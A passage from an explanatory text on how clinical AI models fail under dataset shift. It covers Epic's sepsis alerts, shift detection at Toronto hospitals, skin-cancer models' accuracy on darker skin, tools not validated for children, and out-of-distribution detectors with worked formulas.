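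Epic released the second version in 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. At Michigan its AUROC was 0.82, the lowest of the four health systems; the highest was 0.92. Excluding scores recorded after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis lowered Michigan's figure only to 0.80, so the new version seems to depend much less on what doctors have already noticed. Most of its alerts are still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% of the Michigan patients with an alert had sepsis, and 20% to 26% did elsewhere. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

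Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the second version silently before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied to the same patients. A hospital comparing accuracy between years could therefore mistake a change of definition for a distribution shift. The team also calculated accuracy for each week from March to August 2024 and found no decline. Tracking accuracy this way is the most direct check, but a hospital can do it only after it knows which patients developed sepsis.

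### Detecting a shift before the outcomes are known

Subasri and colleagues looked for a check that could be done without waiting. Every 24 hours, their model estimated whether a patient on a general medicine ward would die in hospital within the next two weeks. It used 91 items, including laboratory results, blood transfusions and imaging reports. They trained it on patients admitted to the seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on those admitted in 2019 and 2020. The study used only stored records, and no clinician saw the predictions.

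The method for detecting a shift had five steps:

1. Choose a reference set of patients, such as those admitted before a laboratory changed its tests, and a newer set to compare with it.
2. Train a model on the reference set, run both sets through it and keep only its outputs. This replaces dozens of measurements per patient with something much easier to compare.
3. Test whether the two collections of outputs differ by more than chance would produce.
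4. Repeat the test with larger and larger samples, to see how many patients it needs.
5. Move a 14-day window through the records one day at a time, to find out when the change happened.

The test in the third step uses a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a formula for how similar two outputs are, and combines three averages:

discrepancy² = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the new set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

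If nothing has changed, a new patient resembles a reference patient about as much as reference patients resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. The test then gives a *p*-value, the probability of a discrepancy at least this large if both sets of patients came from the same source. The researchers chose this combination after trying several methods on data they had deliberately altered.

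Daily testing needs a strict cut-off. With the customary *p* below 0.05, a hospital should expect false alarms on about 18 days a year even if nothing changes. The study's best results came from a cut-off of 0.01, which reduces false alarms to about four days a year, and from testing 1,000 admissions at a time. At the study's average rate, one hospital would take about six months to admit 1,000 patients, and all seven together would take nearly four weeks, about as long as Michigan's nurses and committee took to act.

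A detected shift is not necessarily harmful. Because the records were old, the researchers could look up which patients had died and find out which shifts had been harmful.

| Change | Shift detected? | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | No | Similar accuracy for both |
| New troponin test at two hospitals | No | No harmful shift identified |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No | Transferred successfully |
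| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes | AUROC down 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over; mixed results for younger ones |
| Fewer BNP tests (used for suspected heart failure) at one hospital | Yes | AUROC down 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system |
| Fewer D-dimer tests (used for suspected blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes | AUROC down 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for cancers |

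A hospital that watched only for new equipment would have missed the harmful changes in how often doctors ordered tests. The model's AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but another measure of accuracy, which depends on how many of the patients marked as high-risk go on to die, fell by 0.26. This is a reason not to rely on one measure.

Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. But fine-tuning the model on more and more community patients made it steadily worse at academic hospitals. The researchers also simulated a system that retrained whenever the test detected a shift, and this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version used the previous 60 days of records, to allow for the delay in learning who had died.

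Subasri and colleagues report that this system's AUROC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged. A gap that large is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored 0.56 or less, but the AUROCs reported for major groups of illness in the 2019–2020 test data are between 0.75 and 0.87. The improvement itself is more credible than its reported size, which may be a misprint.

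### What a clinician can infer from a rise in alerts

A nurse who sees many more alerts than last month can tell that something has changed, but not what. More patients may have sepsis, in which case dismissing the alerts would be dangerous. The ward may have sicker patients, a new disease may resemble sepsis, or doctors may be ordering more of the tests and drugs that raise the score.

Following up single alerts would hardly help the nurse choose between these explanations, as with Mia's recalls in breast screening, but counting the alerts quickly shows how large the change is. At the average hospital in the 24-hospital study, alerts rose from 40 to 57 a day, or about 120 more each week. A committee that sees such a jump can review a sample of the alerts and check how many came from patients with the new disease.

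A diagnosis of COVID-19 is better evidence about one patient than the general rise in alerts, because it offers another explanation for the fever. In the invented example, a patient with a fever and no COVID-19 still has a 35% chance of bacterial sepsis, slightly more than before the new disease arrived. A nurse who began to dismiss every alert would be wrong to do so for these patients. A COVID-19 diagnosis is a reason to give the alert less weight, but not to ignore it, since the virus itself can cause sepsis.

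Dismissing alerts one by one also doesn't reduce the workload, because someone still has to open each alert and think about the patient before rejecting it. Under pressure, staff may stop checking and reject true alerts along with false ones. IHPI notes that the alert-volume study did not quantify this kind of fatigue, so how often it happened in 2020 is unknown. One nurse's dismissals also don't help the next nurse unless someone collects them. At Michigan, the nurses' complaints reached a committee that could act for the whole hospital.

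A hospital that suspends alerts loses any true warnings the model would have given. At Michigan that loss was probably small, because only about one alert in 38 before the pandemic had pointed to a patient with sepsis whose antibiotics were late. The hospital could also keep calculating scores while the alerts were off. Kamran and colleagues had scores for the whole of 2020, and a hospital can use scores calculated without alerts to judge when the alerts are worth restoring.

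Milder measures were possible, such as silencing alerts only for patients with confirmed COVID-19 or raising the threshold, though a higher threshold would have cut true alerts as well as false ones. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated another measure, blocking repeat alerts for eight hours after the first. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. They would have preferred to test both versions of the model silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. When staff rely on a model this way, a committee that suspends it also has to arrange another way of looking for sepsis.

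## Patients missing from the training data: darker skin and children

COVID-19 did not exist when Epic built its sepsis model, so researchers could compare the model's alerts before and after the disease arrived. Other mismatches are present from a model's first day of use, because its developers had few or no examples from some existing groups of patients. Models that diagnose skin disease have learned mostly from light skin, and many models that read scans have learned mostly from adults. A clinician can usually see that a patient has dark skin or is a child, which makes this an easy reason to override a model, but the evidence supports doing so for only some models.

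### Three skin-cancer models at Stanford

Many collections of skin images are labelled by eye, without a biopsy. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) instead gathered 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. They graded skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from types I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They matched the 207 images of dark skin (types V and VI) with 208 of light skin (types I and II) as closely as they could by diagnosis, sex, age and date. Each set contained just under 50 cancers.

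They tested three models that classify a lesion as benign or malignant. ModelDerm is available online, DeepDerm follows a well-known earlier design, and the third is named after HAM 10000, the public image collection it was trained on.

| AUROC | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM 10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Stanford images, all | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Stanford images, light skin | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
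| Stanford images, dark skin | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Stanford images, common diseases only | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

All three models did worse on dark skin, but most of their loss of accuracy also occurred on light skin. DeepDerm's AUROC fell by 0.27 between its original test and Stanford's light-skinned patients, and by another 0.11 between those patients and the dark-skinned ones. Part of the drop across both groups is probably due to harder cases, since a doctor had found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy. Uncommon diseases explain another part. All three models improved when those were removed, and ModelDerm's AUROC was no longer lower on dark skin, although the other two models still did worse there. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that DeepDerm's training data included images from the same sites, so an unfamiliar hospital is a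 less likely explanation for that model's drop.

The models' rates of missed cancers are more alarming than their AUROCs. DeepDerm detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin, while ModelDerm detected 41% and 12%. The HAM 10000 model had the best AUROC but classified most lesions as benign on every skin tone because its threshold did not suit the new images, as happened with Mia in Grampian.

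A doctor would have been right to ignore DeepDerm on dark skin, where it did no better than guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM 10000 model by training them further on the Stanford images. DeepDerm's AUROC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM 10000 model's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. On dark skin, both now did better than three dermatologists who had judged the same photographs. Whether a patient's dark skin is a good reason to override a model can therefore depend on which version the doctor is using.

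### Skin tone or disease?

Results from later tests differ on how much skin tone matters. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin. In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested a general-purpose chatbot on 324 biopsy-confirmed images. It was significantly worse at identifying melanoma on skin types III to VI than on types I and II.

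A newer model from the same company, OpenAI, showed no such decline. In *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) tested the model on 460 biopsy-confirmed lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups. They describe its performance as broadly consistent across the groups, but their figures vary more than that suggests. From magnified images alone, GPT-5.2 caught 83% of the malignant lesions in the second-darkest group (40 of 48) and 38% in the second-lightest (18 of 48), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It also classified only 56% of all the lesions correctly, and because half were malignant, guessing would have done nearly as well. A model can therefore be too inaccurate for clinicians to follow on any skin tone, even if it has no bias against dark skin.

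Such tests are hard to interpret partly because patients with different skin tones may also have different diseases. If a model trained on skin cancers fails on a dark-skinned patient with eczema, the cause could be the skin tone, the eczema or both. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects. They trained one model on skin cancers and similar growths and took three more from other developers. They then left all four unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of each.

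The cancer model had a balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers, averaged across categories) of 0.62 on familiar conditions. It scored 0.21 on a collection dominated by other conditions, such as inflammation and infection. Guessing among the seven categories would score 0.14. On Daneshjou's images, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was only 0.10 to 0.18 across the four models. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, and another model did worst on the darkest.

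Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. That seems right, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. The skin-tone test was a yes-or-no question, on which guessing scores 0.5, so a gap of 0.14 is more than a quarter of the range between guessing and a perfect score. Rescaling both tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1 shrinks the disease effect for the cancer model from about three times the skin-tone gap to less than twice. The skin-tone gaps are also uncertain, because each group had only 55 to 77 test images and chance alone will put the gap between the best and worst groups above zero.

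Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors had asked Stanford dermatologists for remote advice. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) took a model trained on 41,290 cases from elsewhere and tested it on 2,500 from Stanford. Accuracy had no significant association with the patient's age, sex or skin type. It did vary with the type of condition and with whether a panel of dermatologists agreed on the diagnosis. Infections such as ringworm were more common at Stanford than in the training data. When the researchers selected Stanford cases to match the training mix of conditions, accuracy rose by 10.0 percentage points on clinicians' photographs and 8.4 on patients' own. The non-significant result does not prove that skin type made no difference, but the effect of the conditions was large enough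 to detect in the same data.

Skin tone still affects what a model learns. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on one skin-tone group generally outperformed a general model trained on a balanced mix. Merging the light and intermediate groups could worsen performance, so a broad label such as "lighter skin" may hide differences that affect how well a model performs.

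### Doctors using a model that worked equally well on all skin tones

Doctors are less accurate on dark skin too. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries for an online experiment with 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases. For each photograph, doctors entered up to three possible diagnoses, then saw a model's suggestion, which they could ignore, add to their list or make their leading diagnosis.

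The model was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin tones. The researchers also corrected a random 65% of the model's mistakes to imitate a future system with 84% accuracy, and showed some doctors this version instead.

Without help, dermatologists included the right disease among their possible diagnoses in 38% of cases, and primary-care doctors did so in 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin, though for dermatologists the difference was statistically significant only for the leading diagnosis. On the eight main diseases, the ordinary model raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. But it also widened the gap in primary-care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points, with no significant widening found among dermatologists.

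Since the model's suggestions were right about equally often on light and dark skin, the primary-care doctors must have made poorer use of them on dark skin. Wrong suggestions did little harm, as doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the model was wrong. The doctors therefore probably rejected more of the correct suggestions on dark skin. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists may not know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Doctors, like models, can lack examples, and the primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light.

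Doctors in the experiment learned the right answer after every image, so they could judge the model's reliability more easily than in a clinic. But they had less information about the patient, with only one photograph and no medical history. The screen layout also affected their choices. When the button for adopting the model's suggestion as the leading diagnosis came last instead of first, dermatologists' accuracy with the model was 12 points lower, a bigger difference than skin tone made.

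### A child's scan that the tool did not prioritise

With children, the problem can be that the tool gives no output for a clinician to distrust. An appendix to the Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance describes an emergency department that used an AI tool to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child with bleeding inside the skull had a scan there during a busy shift. The tool was not approved for children and did not prioritise the scan. The radiographer who took the scan noticed the abnormality but did not alert anyone, assuming that the tool would. The radiologist found the scan several hours later.

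The College calls this a misdiagnosis, but the harm came from a delay, not a wrong reading. The radiographer had no output to override, and the relevant evidence was what they had seen on the scan. Nothing could be inferred from the lack of an alert on a child's scan, because the scan had not been assessed, but children's and adults' scans shared one list and were hard to tell apart. The appendix describes the case as both a hypothetical illustration and an anonymised clinical example, so it is better evidence of how such an accident could happen than that this one did.

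The department kept the tool for adults and moved every child's head scan to the top of the list. This rule works even if no one knows how accurate the tool is on children, but it makes adults' scans wait behind children's scans that are mostly less urgent.

The College also reports that in 2022 the American College of Radiology warned of an AI tool that had failed to detect bleeding in a child's skull. One missed bleed doesn't establish an error rate, and such tools miss bleeds in adults too. The appendix has no figures for how much accuracy adult-trained tools lose on children, but it cites a finding that suitability for children is unclear for 41% of AI devices in radiology. A doctor may therefore be unable to look up whether a tool covers a ten-year-old. The College advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the vendor of which patients a tool has been validated for, and otherwise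 to avoid using it on children or to audit it rigorously.

Clinicians have a stronger reason to set aside an output when the patient is a child than when the patient has dark skin, because a child may fall outside the tool's approved use. The output may still be right, but the tool's published accuracy is not evidence for it. A hospital can also exclude children before the model runs. DERM, a British tool for assessing possible skin cancers, does not accept patients under 18, so clinicians never receive an output for a child.

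### From an under-represented group to one patient

Even where a model makes more errors in a group, overriding it helps only if the clinician makes fewer errors there than the model does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model and a clinician answer the same yes-or-no question and make errors independently. On light skin, the model is wrong 10% of the time and the clinician 12%. On dark skin, those rates rise to 15% and 18%. The model is 50% more likely to be wrong about a dark-skinned patient, but when the two disagree, the clinician is right only about 45% of the time in either group. Overriding the model more often on dark skin would therefore lead to more errors.

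The answer changes if the clinician's error rate stays at 12% on dark skin, because the clinician is then right in 56% of disagreements about these patients. A dermatologist who has treated many dark-skinned patients may therefore have a reason to override the AI where a generalist who has treated few would not.

The number of patients from a group in the training data also doesn't show how well a model will work for that group. ModelDerm was trained on white and Asian patients, yet on common diseases it ranked lesions on the darkest skin types as well as on the lightest. A group can also be common in the data but badly labelled. In Daneshjou's test, the dermatologists recognised 93% of common cancers on light skin from photographs, but only 62% on dark skin. If developers used such opinions as training labels, they would teach a model that many cancers on dark skin are harmless, and adding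 more dark-skinned patients labelled the same way would not correct this. If they also tested the model against such labels, they would count these mistakes as correct answers.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Whether it would flag a dark-skinned patient depends on which image features it compares. Rikhye and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Their model's internal features grouped cases by condition and body part, and its less confident cases included more conditions that were rare in training. A detector built on such features might respond more to an unusual disease than to a patient from a group that was rare in training. That would be useful where differences in disease cause most of the errors, but it would not catch errors from a model that had learned the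 wrong labels for images it had often seen. A detector that compared overall brightness might instead flag dark skin even when the model classifies those images accurately. A date of birth identifies children more reliably than any such score.

The suspected condition and the part of the body are often better guides than the patient's group to whether a case falls outside a skin model's training data. Lesions on the palms and soles make up a larger share of skin cancers in people with dark skin, and DERM does not assess them in any patient. A light-skinned patient with ringworm may be further from a cancer model's training data than a dark-skinned patient with an ordinary mole, though a clinician judging by appearance would assume the reverse.

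### Extra review for one group

British policy already treats skin tone as a reason for a human check. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on treatments and technologies, allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while they gather more evidence. DERM can discharge people with harmless lesions from the urgent cancer pathway without a clinician looking at the images, but NICE requires a review by a healthcare professional for people with black or brown skin. NICE kept this requirement when it last reviewed the guidance in March 2026.

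The requirement exists because evidence is missing, not because of known failures. In two of the main studies, 0% and 1% of the participants had black skin. Newer data from the company showed no missed cancers in people with skin types V and VI, but NICE's committee judged the dataset too small. The gap is not unique to DERM. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that 96% of the participants in PROVE-AI, a prospective study of another melanoma algorithm, were white.

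The argument for extra review is that these patients should not bear the risk of an untested model. That risk can be large. Anyone relying on DeepDerm would have missed three-quarters of the cancers on dark skin. The argument against is that the usual alternative also serves these patients badly. The company told NICE that a third of high-risk skin cancers are wrongly sent to routine waiting lists, where patients may wait up to a year, and that Black and Asian patients end up on these lists more often because clinicians assess them less accurately. The company has an interest in saying so, but Groh's and Daneshjou's results support its claim about clinicians' accuracy. If the model is good, setting it aside for these patients denies them a benefit that other patients receive.

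Much of this conflict disappears if the reviewer is added to the model rather than replacing it, and a positive result from either leads to further tests. Suppose a reviewer catches 59% of cancers on dark skin, as the dermatologists did from photographs in Daneshjou's test, and errs independently of the model. If the model catches 95%, replacing it with the reviewer would cut detection to 59%, while using both would raise it to 98%. If the model catches only 23%, as DeepDerm did, using both would catch 68%, still better than the reviewer alone. The gain would be smaller if the model and the reviewer tended to miss the same cancers.

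Extra review is also a burden, and much of it falls on the patients in the group through additional appointments and biopsies. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers DERM's first three months at a hospital trust in north-west England. Dermatologists reviewed 311 of its assessments remotely and sent 80 patients to be seen in person. Four of them had cancers that DERM had classified as benign, or one for every 20 extra appointments. Nearly all the patients with a recorded ethnicity were white, and the balance of benefit and burden could be different for patients with dark skin.

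A hospital could not tell from its own records how often DERM misses cancers on darker skin. Of the trust's 1,230 lesions, 16 were in patients recorded as Asian and four in patients recorded as African. Even if all 20 lesions were on black or brown skin and 6% were cancer, the national rate among urgent referrals, the trust would see about one cancer a quarter in this group. DERM would have to catch 29 cancers in a row before the trust could be reasonably sure that it misses fewer than one in ten, which would take about six years. Ethnicity is also a crude substitute for skin tone, and experts advised NICE that studies should measure skin colour with an instrument.

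Hospitals that pool their results could find out much sooner whether a model is reliable for dark-skinned patients, provided that they record the model's output, the reviewer's decision and the patient's final diagnosis. Without this record, they may continue the extra review when it is no longer needed or keep using a model that is unsafe for these patients.

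## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: tests on skin, lung-sound and movement models

A hospital can identify a child from a date of birth and a scanner upgrade from an image header. It needs an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to catch mismatches with the training data that no record mentions, such as ink on the skin, a disease the model never learned, or a scan sent to the wrong software. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, added three detectors to already trained health models and tested them on data from other sources. Two of the detectors caught nearly every input unrelated to the task, such as a photograph of a face given to a skin model, but they missed most skin images from another collection, which are closer to what a clinician would submit.

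### Three health models on data from elsewhere

The skin model assigns an image to one of seven kinds of lesion. It was trained on HAM10000, the public collection also used to train one of the models in Daneshjou's test. The lung-sound model labels a recording as normal, wheeze, crackle, or both. The movement model uses motion-sensor readings to classify a person as having Parkinson's disease or not.

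| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on similar data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 92.05% | 74.00% (ISIC 2017, another skin collection) |
| Lung sound | 78.50% | 2.10% (recordings from another stethoscope) |
| Movement | 82.01% | 26.67% (healthy people imitating Parkinson's movements) |

The skin result is the easiest to interpret. The lung-sound model's accuracy was 2.10%, while guessing among the four possible labels would get about a quarter right, so the model made systematic mistakes. A difference in recording format or labelling could cause them. The movement result is also doubtful, because it is debatable what a model should answer when a healthy person imitates a patient.

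The models gave a diagnosis even when the data was unrelated to the task. The skin model classified every face as a vascular lesion, a growth of blood vessels, and assigned photographs of animals and vehicles to various kinds of lesion. The lung-sound model labelled speech, footsteps and laughter as crackles or other lung sounds. A classifier of this design cannot reject an input because it always divides a total probability of 100% among its classes.

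### Four ways to score an input

All three models are neural networks, which process an input in a series of layers. Each layer before the last turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called features. The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each class. A detector can use the logits, the features or both.

The standard baseline uses the logits. With *n* classes and logits *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the model's probability for class *k* is

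*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

where exp(*z*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*. This formula is the softmax function. The detector's score is the largest of the probabilities, and a low score leads to a flag. If there are three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the score is 0.67. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that this score tends to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or unfamiliar ones, and proposed it for detecting both.

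Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, although they are all much higher. The energy score keeps this information:

*E* = −*T* log[exp(*z*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*z*ₙ/*T*)]

Here log is the natural logarithm, and *T* is a constant called the temperature, which Park and colleagues set to 1. The energy is −2.4 for the smaller logits and −12.4 for the larger ones. High energy means the input produced little support for any class, so the detector flags inputs whose energy is above a threshold.

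The Mahalanobis distance uses features instead. It measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, relative to how much the training features vary:

*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

In this formula, *f* is the list of the input's features and *μ* is the average list for one class in the training data. *Σ* is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, *Σ*⁻¹, in effect divides by that variation. The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the result is a single number. The detector calculates the distance to every class and keeps the smallest.

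Suppose a class has two uncorrelated features with means of 0 and variances of 1 and 4. The formula then reduces to *f*₁²/1 + *f*₂²/4. An input with features (3, 2) has a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10. If the features follow a bell curve, 95% of the class has a squared distance below 5.99, so the detector flags this input. An input at (1, 2) has a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 and passes. An input at (0, 4) has a squared distance of 4 and also passes, even though it is farther from the centre than (3, 2) in ordinary distance, because the second feature varies more in the training data and a value of 4 is not unusual enough to flag.

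Gram matrices record which features occur together. At one layer, let *F* be a table with a row for each feature and a column for each position in the input. The Gram matrix of order *p* is

*G* = [*F*ᵖ (*F*ᵖ)ᵀ]^(1/*p*)

where the power and the root apply to each entry separately. An entry of *G* is large if two features are strong in the same places, and a higher order gives more weight to the strongest values. The detector stores the lowest and highest value of each entry for each class in the training data. For a new input, it measures how far the entries fall outside the stored range for the predicted class and adds up these deviations across the layers. A face may contain the same pinks and browns as a skin lesion, for example, but in combinations that no lesion in the training data had.

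### Foreign inputs and similar ones

Park and colleagues tested the energy, Mahalanobis and Gram detectors, setting each threshold to falsely flag 5% of familiar inputs. The table shows the share of unfamiliar inputs each detector caught at that setting. Flagging inputs at random at the same rate would catch 5%.

| Model and unfamiliar input | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: faces | 100% | 95.0% | 0% |
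| Skin: animals and vehicles | 99.8% | 95.1% | 5.1% |
| Skin: ISIC 2017 | 10.1% | 25.9% | 14.3% |
| Lung sound: audio from YouTube | 98.0% | 96.6% | 8.1% |
| Lung sound: another stethoscope | 45.6% | 41.8% | 7.3% |
| Movement: walking, jogging, sitting | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Movement: imitated Parkinson's | 98.0% | 99.0% | 70.0% |

The Mahalanobis detector flagged all the faces but only 10.13% of the ISIC 2017 images, about twice the share expected by chance. Park and colleagues describe ISIC 2017 as an earlier version of HAM10000, so its images may not be very unfamiliar. But the model's accuracy was 18 percentage points lower on them, and the detector would have given a clinician almost no warning of the drop.

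The lung-sound result is more worrying. If the figures hold for all 336 recordings from the other stethoscope, the Mahalanobis detector would fail to flag about 183 of them, and the model would be right on at most seven of those. But the imitated Parkinson's movements show that similar inputs are not always hard to catch.

The energy score detected none of the faces, although its AUROC for telling them from skin images was 0.80. This can happen if the faces have higher energy than most skin images but lower energy than the top 5%. As with Mia, a respectable AUROC did not guarantee good results at the threshold in use. Park and colleagues also left out the extra training that the score's inventors had found to improve it, so their test probably understates how well the method can perform.

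### What a flag is worth in a thousand scans

Most scans in a clinic are familiar, so even a low error rate on familiar scans produces many false flags. If 20 of 1,000 scans were unfamiliar and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the other 980, it would produce 49 false flags, more than twice the number of unfamiliar scans.

| | Detector that catches 95% | Detector that catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
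| True flags | 19 | 2 |
| False flags | 49 | 49 |
| Share of flagged scans that are unfamiliar | 28% | 4% |
| Unfamiliar scans without a flag | 1 | 18 |
| Share of unflagged scans that are unfamiliar | 0.1% | 1.9% |

With the weaker detector, 1.9% of unflagged scans are unfamiliar, compared with 2% of all scans, so the lack of a flag provides almost no reassurance. A hospital that installed this detector because it caught every face in a demonstration could easily trust the lack of a flag too much.

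Even the stronger detector would not justify overriding the model on every flagged scan. If the invented error rates from the first section applied here, the model would err on 5% of familiar scans and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and the clinician on 12% and 15%. Among the 68 scans flagged by the stronger detector, the model would then be wrong on about 12.0% and the clinician on about 12.8%, so overriding all of them would gain nothing. Among the 51 flagged by the weaker detector, the model would be wrong on 6% and the clinician on 12%, so overriding all of them would double the errors.

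These figures assume that the wrongly flagged scans are ordinary. If they tend to be odd or difficult, the model may do worse on them, and the flags would be somewhat more useful. Still, a flag is a better reason to look for a cause than to reject the output. A clinician who opens the scan can see at once whether it shows the wrong part of the body, and can dismiss the flag if nothing is unusual. This works less well for a new scanner or an unfamiliar disease, which may not be obvious from the scan.

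Detecting foreign inputs is still useful where software processes scans before anyone looks at them. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, give the example of an image archive that sends scans of other body parts to a lung-cancer tool. When they ran such a tool on scans of healthy abdomens, it outlined a lung tumour in about two-thirds of them.

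### Later tests on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, testing 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. Its three models classify cells in microscope images of tumours, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The near inputs mostly contained an unfamiliar disease, species or instrument, often with a change of equipment as well.

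| Detector | What it uses | Average AUROC on near inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | Features from many layers, weighted using unfamiliar examples | 0.96 |
| ViM | Features from the layer before the logits, and the logits | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | Features from the layer before the logits | 0.79 |
| Softmax | Logits | 0.53 |
| Energy | Logits | 0.49 |

The softmax and energy scores detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as guessing. Both rely on the model being less confident about such inputs, but it was often more confident. When the instrument model labelled a familiar image as a grasper, a type of surgical forceps, its average probability was 79%. The average for the same label was 94% on images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. A clinician who took high confidence as a sign of a familiar case would have been misled.

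Gutbrod and colleagues call the top result potentially misleading, because the method seems to respond mainly to changes in equipment. It separated tumour cells almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution all differed from those in the training data, but did much worse when only the type of cancer had changed. A detector like this might catch a scanner upgrade such as Grampian's, but it could miss a patient with an unfamiliar disease on the usual machine. The researchers also used examples of unfamiliar images to set the method's weights, which a hospital cannot do if it cannot predict what will go wrong.

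An input that looks foreign to a person can be hard for software to detect. For the instrument model, ViM and the one-layer Mahalanobis detector had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.76 on near inputs, but only 0.55 and 0.51 on far inputs, which came from bowel examinations and eye surgery. The instrument model was highly confident that the bowel images contained no instrument, and it may often have been right.

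Surgical ink can change a melanoma detector's results and is also difficult to recognise as unfamiliar. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained skin models on images without ink or colour charts, then tested 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs on images that had them. Most methods did better when the colour resembled the lesions the model had learned to analyse. For example, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The researchers recoloured some charts to check that colour itself was responsible.

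The Mahalanobis formula helps explain this odd result. Colour varies widely among ordinary lesions, so the formula divides colour differences by a large variance, as it did for the second feature in the example above. Black ink can therefore change the features considerably and still produce a small distance. Purple, which is often the colour of surgical skin markers, was also harder to detect than red.

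Some mismatches are easier to find in the records than in the image. *CURE-OOD* (2026) provides tests for models that predict survival from CT scans. It divides the scans by settings such as exposure time and X-ray tube current, and differences in these settings changed the model's confidence. A hospital that records these settings can compare them directly with those of the training scans. Anthony and colleagues chose ink and charts partly because such records would not reveal them.

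### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A clinician deciding whether to override needs to know whether the model is wrong, but a detector that is good at spotting unfamiliar inputs may be poor at predicting the model's errors. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) measured both abilities in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained models on breast ultrasound images without written annotations and on skin images without rulers, then used images with annotations or rulers as the unfamiliar inputs.

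On the ultrasound images, one model's Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.77 for recognising the annotations but 0.53 for telling wrong diagnoses from right ones. Its softmax score was worse at recognising annotations (0.56) but better at identifying wrong diagnoses (0.66). Neither score predicts errors well enough to determine whether a clinician should override the model in a single case.

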